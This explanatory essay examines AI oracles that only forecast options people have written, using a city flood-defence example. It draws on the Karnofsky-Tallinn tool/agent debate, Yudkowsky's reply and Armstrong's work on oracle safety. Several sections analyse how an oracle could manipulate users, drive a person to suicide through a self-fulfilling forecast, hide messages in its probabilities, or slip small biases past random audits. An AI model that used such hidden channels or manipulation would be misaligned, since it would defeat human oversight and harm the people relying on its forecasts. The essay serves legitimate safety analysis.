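# Oracles that only evaluate options people have written

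## What is an oracle that only evaluates options?

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action. People read the answers and decide what to do. Researchers have discussed oracles for well over a decade as a way to get some use out of an AI that would be too dangerous to let act freely.

An evaluation-only oracle has the further restriction that it may not suggest courses of action of its own. People write down the options they are considering, and the oracle forecasts what each would lead to. The hope is that any action taken will be one that a person thought of and wrote down, while the oracle helps with predicting the consequences, something people often do badly.

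### Four jobs in one decision

Making a decision involves four jobs. The first is to write the options, which are descriptions of actions the people deciding could take. The second is to forecast the results of each option. The third is to value those results, by judging how bad each would be and how much of one is worth giving up to avoid another. The fourth is to choose. A person deciding what to cook does all four in a few seconds without noticing that they are separate. A city government often divides them among different people. Engineers write the options, consultants forecast the results, and councillors argue about values and then vote.

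The generator is the person or machine that writes the options. The menu is the list of options given to the oracle for one decision. AI designs differ in which of the four jobs they assign to the machine.

| Design | Writes the options | Forecasts results | Values results | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | machine | machine | machine | machine, which then acts |
| Route planner | machine | machine | machine, by a measure the user picks | people |
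| Oracle that answers "What should we do?" | machine | machine | machine, by its reading of the question | people |
| Evaluation-only oracle | people | machine | people | people |

Route-planning software does three of the four jobs involved in choosing a route. It finds the routes, estimates how long each will take and sorts them by time. The driver still picks the route and drives the car, but a driver who accepts the top route has chosen from a list that the software wrote and ranked. An oracle that only evaluates options does just the forecasting, and people write the options. In a looser version, people also supply a formula for scoring results, and the oracle returns a ranking. The strict version returns only forecasts.

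### Conditional forecasts and the flood example

Each of the oracle's answers is a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an outcome given that the people deciding take a named option. The usual notation is P(outcome | option), where the bar means "given".

Suppose the council of a coastal city whose low-lying districts flood is considering a sea wall, restored wetlands, and buying out the homes most at risk. The question "Would a sea wall protect the city?" is too vague for any later event to show whether the answer was right or wrong. It leaves out the wall's height, route, and completion date. "Protect" might mean no flooding, no deaths, or less damage than last time. The question also needs an end date, because almost any wall will hold for a year and perhaps none will hold for five hundred.

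An answerable question needs a clear option, a clear outcome and a date. So the council's staff write the menu out properly:

- Sea wall: a wall 3 kilometres long and 4.5 metres high along the harbour front, complete by the end of 2032.
- Restored wetlands: 200 hectares of salt marsh on the seaward side of the low districts, with planting complete by the end of 2032.
- Buyouts: an offer to buy the 900 lowest-lying homes at market value, open until the end of 2032, and demolition of every home that the city buys.

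Even these options leave something open, such as who maintains the wall. An option is underspecified if its wording leaves open choices that affect its results. The staff also list the outcomes they care about, each dated the end of 2050. The oracle then fills in a table. The figures here are invented for illustration.

| Option taken | A flood enters 500 or more homes | The city spends over 400 million dollars on the option | 1,000 or more people leave the low districts |
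|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | 12% | 70% | 10% |
| Restored wetlands | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| Buyouts | 18% | 25% | 85% |

The top left figure, P(flood | sea wall) = 0.12, means that if the city builds the sea wall, there is a 12 per cent chance that at least one flood enters 500 or more homes by the end of 2050. The useful comparisons are between figures in the same column, which show how the chance of one outcome differs between options. Neither the rows nor the columns have to add up to 100 per cent, because the city might suffer all of these outcomes under an option, or none. Since the city will take only one option, only that option's row can be checked against what happens.

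Councillors who accept every forecast in the table can still disagree about which option to choose. Suppose one councillor gives a major flood 6 penalty points, overspending 2 points and the departure of a thousand residents 1 point. She calculates each option's expected penalty by multiplying each probability by its points and adding the results. The wall comes to 0.72 + 1.40 + 0.10 = 2.22, the wetlands to 2.30 and the buyouts to 2.43, so she votes for the wall, which has the lowest total. A colleague who gives a flood only 3 points but otherwise agrees with her gets 1.86, 1.40 and 1.89, and prefers the wetlands. A third agrees with the first about floods and money but sees no harm in people moving to higher ground. His totals are 2.12, 2.10 and 1.58, so he prefers the buyouts. The three disagree about values, and the strict design leaves that disagreement for them to resolve.

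### Karnofsky's program

The word "oracle" predates this use of it. LessWrong's reference page *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the word in the same way and assumes that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users. Its remedies are a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it, and a low-bandwidth oracle, which can pass on only a little information. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) uses the word more narrowly, for a system that makes predictions to answer questions about the future. The broader 2012 definition does not specify who writes the options, so the city could ask such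 an oracle "How should we deal with the floods?" and get back a plan that nobody at city hall had considered.

The version in which people supply the action appears in a transcript released by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Holden Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn was a programmer and co-founder of Skype. They were discussing whether the Singularity Institute, a small group that worked on making future superhuman AI safe, was doing anything useful. Karnofsky doubted that such an AI would have to act in the world. He argued that if a computer can calculate how the world would respond to different actions, its designers can have it only report the results. Tallinn's first worry was that a powerful enough system might convert the planet into computing hardware to do the calculation.

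Three days later Karnofsky emailed a two-line program that is an evaluation-only oracle in its simplest form. The first line was `$prediction = prediction_function ($data, $hypothetical_action);` and the second was `print $prediction;`. Someone outside the program supplies one hypothetical action, the function predicts what would follow, and the result appears on a screen. The program has no list of actions, no goal and no ranking.

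The proposal changed on 15 May, when Karnofsky compared his system to Google Maps, which gives the user directions to a chosen destination. Those directions are options, so in this version the software writes the options. On 18 May he set out the proposal in pseudocode, a notation halfway between English and a programming language, and called it "Google Maps AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.) The pseudocode goes as follows.

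`utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());`

This line turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good it is. Karnofsky supposed that a human-level understanding of what the user wants would be enough for this. If a city official types "protect us from floods at a reasonable price", this line has to settle what the three councillors could not agree on: how much is reasonable, and how many families the city may move to avoid one flood.

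`foreach $action in $all_possible_actions {`

Here a loop begins. The program takes up every possible action in turn and runs the next three lines on each.

`$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data);`

This function makes the forecast using `$data`, a fixed body of information larger than any person could absorb. As written, it returns a single outcome for each action, whereas a conditional forecast would give a probability. Karnofsky thought it was the only function in the program that needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

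`$utility = utility_function($action_outcome);`

The program values the outcome by the rule it built at the start.

`if ($utility > $leading_utility) { $leading_utility = $utility; $leading_action = $action; }`

If the current action scores better than the best so far, the program keeps it and drops the previous best. When the loop ends, one action is left.

`report($leading_action);`

The program shows the user the winning action. Karnofsky imagined a display that splits the action into parts and gives predictions for different times and assumptions. His point was that nothing in the program carries out the action.

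When people write the options, only the `foreach` line changes. A menu replaces `$all_possible_actions`, so for the city the loop runs three times. Karnofsky had listed `$all_possible_actions` as a fixed input, like the data, which hid the enormous work of producing it. Twenty heights, fifty routes, ten materials and thirty completion dates already make 300,000 different sea walls, and the list would also have to include other kinds of options, such as wetlands.

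With only that line changed, the program would still score the three options by its own reading of the request and report one winner. To get the strict design, the programmer also deletes the utility function and the comparison, and prints everything:

```
foreach $option in $menu {
  foreach $outcome in $list_of_outcomes {
    print forecast($outcome, $option, $data);
  }
}
```

People write both lists. What is left is close to the two-line program of 13 May, inside a pair of loops.

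Tallinn's doubts were about the forecasting function, which is the same in every version. When Karnofsky asked which function worried him, Tallinn picked `prediction_function`, and he later called it "a rug" under which all the potential issues were swept. Karnofsky replied that comparing several courses of action just means estimating the results of each without performing it, and that human beings do this safely all the time. The reply shows that forecasting and acting are different operations, but it is less reassuring about what a very powerful forecaster might do while working out an answer. People are also a poor comparison, since their forecasts are so often biased towards what they want. Replacing `$all_possible_actions` with a list of options written by people does not affect this risk.

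Tallinn also pointed out that somebody could easily turn the predictor into an agent by writing a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best packets to send over the internet in pursuit of some goal (his example was removing the oxygen from the atmosphere). Asked whether such an extension was trivial, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." Restricting a predictor to options people have written is therefore partly a rule about how people use it, and a predictor that meets the restriction today could break it tomorrow without any internal change. They never settled how likely the benign version was. Karnofsky expected the first AGI to be of the Google Maps kind. Tallinn put less than 10 per cent on that happening without side effects and without anybody using the system to create another class of AGI.

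Karnofsky returned to the subject in a critique of the Singularity Institute, reproduced in the 2012 forum thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He distinguished a "tool" from an "agent". Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data, but the tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent executes the action. He also distinguished a tool from an oracle, because the discussions he had read described an oracle as a boxed agent with motives that its keepers had to restrain, whereas a tool would have no motives. If an oracle is simply an AI that answers questions and takes no other action, both the tool and the boxed agent are oracles. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern traces the tool idea to the 2011 exchange but suspects that somebody had proposed it before.

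In his critique, Karnofsky thought, without great confidence, that intelligence involves two separable steps before any action: considering several possible actions and scoring each one. He wanted this separation so that programmers could stop after the scoring and leave out the execution. An evaluation-only oracle depends on separating the first two steps from each other. If that is possible, people can do the considering and leave only the scoring to the oracle. His evidence for separability was ordinary software, most of which does simpler things than forecast the future of a city.

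A commenter in the same thread questioned what the forecasting function computes. "Given that the city builds the wall" can mean that the city builds it, for whatever reason, and the function forecasts the effects. It can also mean that somebody learns that the city has built it. Cities that build walls tend to have worse storms, so the news alone might raise the flood forecast to, say, 20 per cent, although the wall itself only ever lowers the risk. Or the function might forecast what follows if the computer prints a certain answer, which depends partly on how the council reacts to the printout. A council comparing options needs a forecast of the effects of each option, and a designer would have to build that meaning into the function because the phrase "given that" doesn't specify it.

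### What remains when people write the menu

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered the critique in 2012. He listed four components of the Google Maps AGI that he called "magical", meaning only that no one had yet explained how they work: an understanding of the user's goals, a model of the world good enough to predict consequences, a planner that finds a good action without trying every action, and a way of explaining the result to the user.

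Karnofsky's pseudocode hides the planner, the part that comes up with options. Yudkowsky observed that Google Maps does not check all possible routes. Route-finding programs look at promising routes first, and the faster ones do not guarantee finding the best. Even a perfect evaluator can be very little help in finding options worth evaluating. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution to a Rubik's cube, but by Yudkowsky's account it took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Forecasting the effects of a sea wall is much harder than counting moves, so the cube makes evaluation look easier than it is. Yudkowsky also concluded that the plan a planning machine produces depends partly on which plans are easy for its search method to find.

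When people write the options, the oracle doesn't need a planner, at least in its outer program. It can evaluate a list of three options, for example, without searching for plans. The drawback is that the list depends on which plans people find easy to invent.

An oracle that only evaluates options needs less understanding of people's goals. In the strict design, it doesn't need to work out how the city weighs floods against money, because councillors do that themselves using the table. But it must still interpret terms like "salt marsh" and "market value" as the staff who wrote them meant them, or its forecast will be about a different project.

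An oracle that only evaluates options people have written also has less to explain. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, considered a tool that lists its own plans for people to pick from, and concluded that the ability to summarise them was "nearly the entirety of the problem". A plan for curing disease might consist of thousands of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, and people would depend on the machine to tell them what the steps amounted to. The council does not need a summary of its own wall, but it may well want to know why the flood figure is 12 per cent, and the reasons can still be hard to explain. Yudkowsky's example was the chess computer Deep Blue, which can output a pawn move, but whose full reason for it is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. An honest forecast from a very large model could be just as hard to follow.

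An oracle that only evaluates options people have written still needs a full world model. The model has to cover storms, concrete, house prices, and what nine hundred households will do when the city offers to buy them out. Of Yudkowsky's four components, it is the only one that stays the same when people write the options, and Tallinn had already identified it as the one to worry about.

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, runs the main current programme for building such a predictor without making it an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) outlined the programme, which is called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its Predictor, which takes a context and a true-or-false statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. To keep the Predictor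 free of goals, its designers rely on consequence-invariant training, which never rewards it for what its answers bring about. They also propose using it as a guardrail that blocks actions too likely to do harm.

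## What danger is removed when people write the options?

An oracle that can only answer questions can still do harm, because people act on its answers. *Thinking inside the box* warned of this in 2012, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats the warning, stating that isolating an oracle guarantees little if its aims conflict with those of its users.

A plan gives a machine more freedom than any other kind of answer, because if people follow a detailed plan, the result is much the same as if the machine had acted itself. When people write the options, the machine cannot answer with a plan of its own. The safety case for this rests on three claims. A machine-written plan can contain harmful parts that its reviewers cannot detect. A plan found by a powerful search may reach its goal in a way nobody wanted. And people understand a plan they wrote better than one written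 for them.

### Harmful parts that reviewers miss

Suppose the council of the flood-prone city asks an oracle for a complete plan and receives drawings, contracts, a work schedule and the software for forty pumps. The city's engineers can check that the wall is high enough. They are much less likely to find a software fault that appears only in one rare kind of storm. Armstrong, in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, warned of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills". *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) describes a similar danger, in which an oracle's hard-to-verify answers serve an intricate plan unknown to the user.

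Those cases are hypothetical, but there is evidence that people also miss faults in work that nobody designed to deceive them. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users reviewed AI-generated data analyses and struggled to identify the safety-critical flaws. Most of them missed that an analysis of peak sales ignored the seasons, which matter a great deal in marketing. They flagged explicit mistakes, such as faulty logic, more often than omissions, so a missing safeguard would also be easy to overlook.

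Experts also leave things unread. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, including some reviews written by AI models. One AI reviewer read a paper's raw code and found a problem that, if real, made the core data wrong. The scientist judging that review said a human reviewer would not have opened the code. Machines can therefore help find hidden faults, but someone has to check what they find. One scientist used Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, to do this. Another thought an AI reviewer was probably right but had not read all the code, so could not be certain.

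Training can make the problem worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of, and approval is an imperfect proxy for correctness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that such an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers, and only programs that passed every test, the models got more right, human approval rose only slightly or even fell, and approval of wrong answers grew much less. It would be hard to reward a flood plan for being correct, because nobody can run it as a test, so developers may be tempted to reward approval instead. If the city takes an option, the forecast for that option can at least be compared with what happens.

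In the evaluation-only design, nobody asks the oracle to write the pump software. The city's engineers write it, and they will make mistakes, but no search will have selected those mistakes for being hard to see.

### Success by an unwanted route

In the LessWrong thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, the commenter Viliam_Bur described how a machine could meet its goal by harming the person who asked it for help. Yudkowsky quoted a simplified version in his reply to Karnofsky. A patient asks a very capable machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. Its builders have set it to find the cheapest answer that will turn out to be technically correct, and it can predict how the patient will react to anything it prints. It prints that he will not be cured, that he will soon die in terrible pain, and that this report is 99.999 per cent reliable. He despairs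 and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction of his death correct.

Another commenter objected that the answer was wrong by the machine's own measure, since if suicide counted as getting rid of the disease, the report was wrong to say he would not get rid of it. Viliam_Bur replied that the measure covered only technical correctness and cost, and that a self-fulfilling prophecy could satisfy both. The suicide counted neither for nor against the answer. Another objection was that a tool would normally work out its answer separately from how to present it, so a programmer would have to build this behaviour in deliberately. Somebody answered that a general-purpose predictor might, by default, treat its own output as one more fact about the world to take into account. They agreed that it depends on the algorithm.

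Now suppose the patient's doctor writes a menu of surgery, tablets and no treatment, and the machine only forecasts survival and cost for each. It no longer searches for the cheapest answer, but this is partly because the strict design also removes its measure of success. If the builders restricted the options but still rewarded the machine for low costs, it could print a 99 per cent chance of death beside every treatment, with the same effect on the patient. Letting people write the options removes the unwanted plan, but preventing harmful false forecasts depends on how the builders train the machine. Even true forecasts may influence a choice by what they draw attention to.

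*Tools versus agents* describes a more general version of the problem. If a search found a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, and so on through the population, the people carrying it out would become suspicious and stop, so the plan would fail and the search would rank it low. The top-ranked plans would be ones that people don't want to stop, at least until it is too late. Human review was meant to be a check on the search, but passing it becomes one of the conditions for a high rank. Armstrong also expected the top-ranked plans to bring people back to the machine for more advice, since a very capable machine is useful for almost any goal.

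A larger search is more likely to find a plan that looks excellent to reviewers but would be disastrous. Suppose one flood plan in a million is like this. If the eight plans that people write are no more likely than others to be among them, the chance that the menu includes one is about 8 in a million. A search through a billion plans would find about a thousand, and if they look better than the other plans, one of them will rank first. Picking the best of eight forecasts still favours options whose forecasts are too optimistic, but far less strongly than picking the best of a billion.

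Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, saw no reason to expect trickery from a tool, since it would have no motives. That is a fair reply to stories about a boxed AI scheming to escape, but a search without motives can still produce an unwanted plan if its score leaves out something people care about. If the score ignores how people react to reading the plan, the search won't favor plans that frighten or charm them. It can still recommend a cheap sea wall that sends the water into the next town, if the score doesn't include that town.

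Scoring plans also brings back disagreements about values. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI, because libertarians and communists would both want it to stay in its box and answer accurately. They would disagree about how it should rank plans for a city, so an oracle keeps this advantage only if it forecasts without scoring plans.

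### Knowing one's own plan

The staff who wrote the buyout option know why it covers 900 homes rather than 1,200, what they considered and dropped, and which parts they haven't thought through. Someone who receives a finished plan sees only what is in it, which may be why the business users had such trouble noticing omissions. Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, and staff who know what each part is for can more easily change the plan after the decision, when the first fifty sales fall through.

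This is the weakest of the three claims. Readers miss flaws in a machine's work, but that doesn't show that authors would find more in their own. Authors can be too fond of their plans, and they may read what they meant instead of what they wrote. And no one person understands every part of a 3-kilometre sea wall. The claim is most convincing for a short option written by a small group, and less so as the project grows.

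### How much an answer can carry

One way to compare the designs is to count how many different answers the machine could give. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and *n* bits can identify one message out of 2ⁿ. The table assumes a menu of eight options with five outcomes each, for a total of forty forecasts.

| Output | Number of possible outputs | Bits |
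|---|---|---|
| A plan of 1,000 words | about 2 to the power 10,000 | roughly 10,000 |
| A choice among 8 options | 8 | 3 |
| 40 probabilities, one digit each | 10 to the power 40 | 133 |
| 40 probabilities, two digits each | 10 to the power 80 | 266 |
| 40 probabilities, three digits each | 10 to the power 120 | 399 |

The figure for the plan assumes 10 bits a word, which is somewhat high. *On the Entropy of Written Spanish* (2009) gives between 9.5 and 10.4 bits a word from word frequencies alone. But words are easier to guess in context, and the same texts give only 3.3 to 5.0 bits a word given the preceding word. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) puts the average across several languages at 8.9 bits from frequencies alone and 5.3 with word order included. For English, *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) found 1.58 bits per character, or about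 8,400 bits for a thousand words of 5.3 characters each. The true figure may be lower for long documents, since *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that the next character in a long text can be almost certain. Even at 3,000 bits, the plan would carry a thousand times as much information as the choice.

These estimates describe ordinary prose, so 10,000 bits is not a strict limit. A machine that could print any sequence of words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could convey 15.6 bits per word, although the result would be gibberish to anyone without the code. The 10,000-bit figure also doesn't measure harm, because much of the information in a plan is in wording that doesn't affect what anybody does.

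The 3 bits limit how far the oracle can determine the council's decision. Whatever the oracle prints, the council will choose one of eight options that people wrote, provided the council keeps to the menu. If the council was going to build the wall anyway, the oracle's influence on the decision may be close to nothing. But the 3 bits do not limit the damage. If one of the eight options would destroy the city, 3 bits are enough to select it, and one bit would be enough on a menu of two.

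The table of numbers can pass on at most 266 bits to anybody. The council's choice of option can reflect only 3 of them. The rest might affect whether residents sell their homes, or what the staff put on next year's menu. They might also carry a hidden message to another program that reads the published table. At 4.7 bits a letter, 266 bits is enough for 56 letters.

An oracle that gives accurate forecasts has much less freedom than this, because the facts largely determine the numbers. It still has some, because nobody can tell a 12 per cent chance from a 13 per cent chance by watching one city. If it could raise or lower each of the forty figures by one point, or leave it unchanged, without anybody noticing, it could hide about 63 bits. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that allowing three significant figures in a probability raises the risk of a secret message, though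 people may then need to ask fewer follow-up questions. Rounding to one digit halves the capacity, but it also hides differences that the council may care about.

The city could go further and have a simple program apply one councillor's penalty points to the table, print the winning option and delete the rest. The output would then be only 3 bits. The councillors would have to agree on the points beforehand, and they wouldn't see why the winner had won.

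### Picking from a list written beforehand

The low-bandwidth oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke relies on a limit of this kind. They assume, as a worst case, that the machine is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises its reward, and that at least one message it could print would lead people to release it, which would earn it the highest reward. An unrestricted oracle would print that message. To prevent this, people write a list *L* of allowed answers in advance and leave out anything that might lead to release. The list might contain only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

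The reward depends on what happens after people have read the answer. In one example, the list contains companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. The reward is

(|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r is the rank that the chosen company's shares achieve. On a list of eight, picking the best performer earns 1, picking the third earns 5/7, and picking the worst earns 0.

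Some choices are harder to judge afterwards. If people fund only the research project that the oracle rates most likely to succeed, they have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a second project at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its own pick does. A funding agency could do this, but it would rarely be practical for a city choosing a flood defence for its harbour, because the city would have to build two.

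The design assumes that the box has no other leaks and that every answer on the list is safe. It also assumes the reward is episodic, meaning the oracle acts only to increase its reward for the next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Two oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, but the two halves might combine into a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

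An answer can also become true because people read it, as when investors rush to buy the shares that the oracle names. The authors therefore recommend what they call "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had said nothing. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely.

A low-bandwidth oracle whose list of answers is a menu of options resembles an evaluation-only oracle, since people have written everything it can recommend, but it also chooses among the options. When it prints "buyouts", it has made the forecasts and weighed floods against money and displaced families, using whatever measure its reward contains. The strict evaluation-only oracle prints its forecasts and leaves the weighing to the councillors, but it releases far more information. The incentives also differ, because an oracle rewarded for picking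 a successful project gains if that project succeeds, whereas designers can reward a forecaster for accuracy whether the news is good or bad.

### When the menu itself is dangerous

People can write dangerous options. A mayor could ask which of three ways to shut down a newspaper would cause the least protest, and an accurate oracle would help him choose. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* acknowledges that owners could put an oracle to selfish or destructive uses. Because the mayor wrote the options himself, the oracle has not given him a scheme that no person could have devised. Good forecasts still make him more dangerous, because he learns which of his schemes will work. The design needs separate rules about who may use the oracle and which options it will forecast.

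People can also include a dangerous option by accident. A person could write "Build the wall according to the attached design", but if another AI produced the attachment, the council would again be reviewing a machine-written plan. The restriction therefore has to cover everything an option refers to.

Another objection is that every option on the menu may be bad. The forecasts offer some protection against this. If all three flood defences have a high chance of failing, the council can see this and ask its staff for more ideas. It should also put "wait a year" on the menu, so it can compare acting with not acting. A low-bandwidth oracle that must name one of the three would not show that they were all bad unless its list included an answer like "none of these". The protection fails in an emergency that leaves no time to write another menu. It also fails if nobody listed the harm as an outcome.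 For example, the table might not show that a wall would ruin the next town.

Many small choices can add up. At 3 bits each, about 3,300 decisions carry as much information as the 1,000-word plan, and an oracle that advises a thousand cities would reach that total in four rounds. But these bits can only select among things people have written, whereas the bits in a plan can describe something nobody has thought of. The selected options can still be harmful in combination. For example, each of five towns on a bay might sensibly build a wall that pushes the water towards its neighbours. The towns can guard against this by adding "all five towns build walls" as an option and asking the oracle to forecast the result.

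A deliberate series of slanted answers is harder to deal with, especially if people base each new set of options on the last answers. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* lists resetting the oracle after every question as a way to prevent long-term manipulation. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests checking a random sample of answers, chosen only after the oracle has given them so that it cannot behave differently on the tests. Armstrong thought that a thousand thorough checks would give a good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness, if people asked only questions that they could eventually answer themselves. Those checks would catch large lies, but small biases in probabilities are harder to find. For a thousand independent events that each have a true probability of 12 per cent, the observed frequency typically varies by about one percentage point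 by chance. An oracle that shifted each of those forecasts by one point in the same direction would probably pass, and it would take nearly ten thousand cases for the bias to be three times the typical chance variation.

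## What is lost when the best option is never written down?

All of that protection comes from excluding the machine's own ideas, some of which might be better than anything people wrote down. Suppose the best way to deal with the floods is to raise the 900 lowest houses on stilts. If nobody at city hall thinks of this, the oracle never forecasts it, and nothing in the table of forecasts shows that it's missing. How much is lost depends on how often people miss good options and how much better the best missed option is than the best one they found.

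### How many good options people miss

Psychologists have studied how people choose between options far more than how they come up with them. In *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) point out that most experiments give people a set of options, whereas someone who has just missed a train has to think of ways to spend the time until the next one.

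Charles Gettys's *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (1983) summarizes some of the most detailed experiments, conducted over six years at the University of Oklahoma. In the main experiment, students played representatives on a committee dealing with the campus parking shortage. They had unlimited time and wrote down every action that came to mind. The researchers pooled the answers, grouped minor variations together, and asked other people to rate how useful each action would be.

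The typical student wrote 11.2 actions, of which about 2.5 scored above 45 on a scale where the best action scored 100. The pooled list had 25 actions above 45. Only 7 per cent of students, probably two people since the percentages look like fractions of thirty, thought of the best action, which was to improve the campus trolley and bus service. The second best, a multi-storey car park, scored 77.5 and occurred to 63 per cent, but the student newspaper had been publicising it heavily.

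The count of 2.5 good actions out of 25 overstates the loss for anyone who will take only one option, since they need only one very good idea. If the two top ideas came up independently, 7 per cent of students had the 100-point action, 59 per cent had the car park as their best, and the other 34 per cent had nothing better than 60. On average, a student's best idea then scored at most 73, which is at least 27 points below the best on the pooled list. The loss would have been larger without the newspaper.

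Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the problem. In a follow-up, the researchers offered one group up to a dollar for each good action, another group 50 cents for every action, and a third nothing extra. The group paid for quantity did slightly better, but the differences were not significant. Students in all three groups guessed that they had missed two or three good actions, when they had missed more than twenty. Gettys called them "fat and happy" and thought they ought to feel "thin and worried". His explanation was that people judge how much they have missed by searching their memories again, so they overlook the same options.

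The students could have thought of much of what they missed. Few suggested painting the lines closer together to fit in more small cars, though presumably all of them had squeezed one more book onto a full shelf. In another experiment, students worked until they could think of nothing else and then received hints. Those given a general strategy, such as finding more parking without building any, added 3.4 distinct actions to the 8.2 they already had. Those given a specific example of the same strategy, such as repainting the lines, added only 1.3. After a week's break, students mostly produced variations on their first week's ideas. Two students who discussed the problem did no better than one student alone, and did worse than two who worked apart and then pooled their lists.

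A city could copy the methods that worked by asking its staff for general strategies (keep the water out, let it in where it does no harm, move whatever it would damage) before anyone writes an option, and then collecting each person's list separately. This might take a lot of staff. If each person has a 7 per cent chance of thinking of the best action, the city would need 32 people working separately for a 90 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

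Parking was somebody else's problem, and students may try harder on their own. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) studied decisions that mattered personally to the people making them. When the full set of good options wasn't obvious, people identified fewer than half of them, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they found. People came up with more and better options when prompted with their own objectives, but they also forget their objectives. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) found that participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant, and considered the missing ones almost as important as the rest. The council relies on people to list both options and objectives, so its table could lack a column of outcomes as easily as a row of options.

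### Experts and first ideas

A city's engineers ought to do better than students, but the evidence is mixed. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 psychology graduate students how their own department could keep attracting good graduate students. They averaged 26 distinct actions each, and ten of the twelve thought of the highest-rated action, giving students more money. The comparison overstates how well they did a little, because the researchers built the pooled list of actions from the same twelve people's answers.

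The same graduates then considered how a penniless Canadian student could get by in Oklahoma without being allowed to work, a problem on which they had no special knowledge. Together they wrote 213 actions, while 12 undergraduates wrote 127. The graduates also scored almost twice as high on a test of thinking up unusual uses for common objects. Engelmann and Gettys therefore attributed the graduates' success to this ability, which psychologists call divergent thinking, and left the value of expertise unsettled. In earlier studies, car mechanics and curriculum advisers had done nearly as badly as novices, though those studies asked for possible explanations rather than actions. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* (2016), however, found that experience did improve the quality of people's options. Prompting people with objectives also improved it, and in some decisions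 could substitute for experience.

Paul Nutt, a management researcher who studied hundreds of decisions in companies, hospitals and public agencies, found that managers tended to settle on one idea early and then debate whether to go ahead with it. In one set of more than 160 decisions, fewer than a third involved a second option, and the decisions with only one failed more often. Nutt only observed these decisions, so something else, such as a rush, may have caused both the lack of alternatives and the failures. A manager who gave an oracle only his favourite plan could learn that it was likely to fail, but not what would work better.

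The best evidence that little is lost comes from sport. In 2003 Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed handball players videos of attacks that froze just as the player with the ball had to act. The players named the first move that came to mind, then any others, and then picked the best. Their first ideas tended to be better than their later ones, and those who listed more options often ended up with a worse choice. Johnson and Raab called the strategy of going with an early idea "take the first". If experts think of options roughly in order of quality, the ones they never reach are mostly poor, and little is lost when an evaluation-only oracle isn't given them.

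This may not apply well to cities. An experienced handball player has seen thousands of similar attacks and learned within seconds how each one ended. Kalis and colleagues note that almost all studies of option generation use tightly constrained situations like this. A city might build one sea wall in a century, and its engineers may retire before a serious storm tests it.

### What a longer menu is worth

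The loss can be estimated if one is willing to make some strong assumptions. Let each option have a true value, let the council learn every value exactly and take the best, and let the values be independent random draws from the same distribution. For a normal distribution (the bell curve), most options are close to average and very good ones are rare. The expected value of the best of *n* options is

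∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of options worth less than x. The formula goes through every possible value x and weights it by the chance that one of the *n* options is worth x while the other *n* − 1 are worth less.

In other fields a few options may be far better than the rest. A Pareto distribution with exponent 2 is a simple model of this. The smallest possible value is 1, and the share of options worth more than *x* is 1/*x*², so one option in a hundred is worth more than 10 and one in ten thousand is worth more than 100. The expected value of the best of *n* options is close to √(π*n*), unless *n* is very small.

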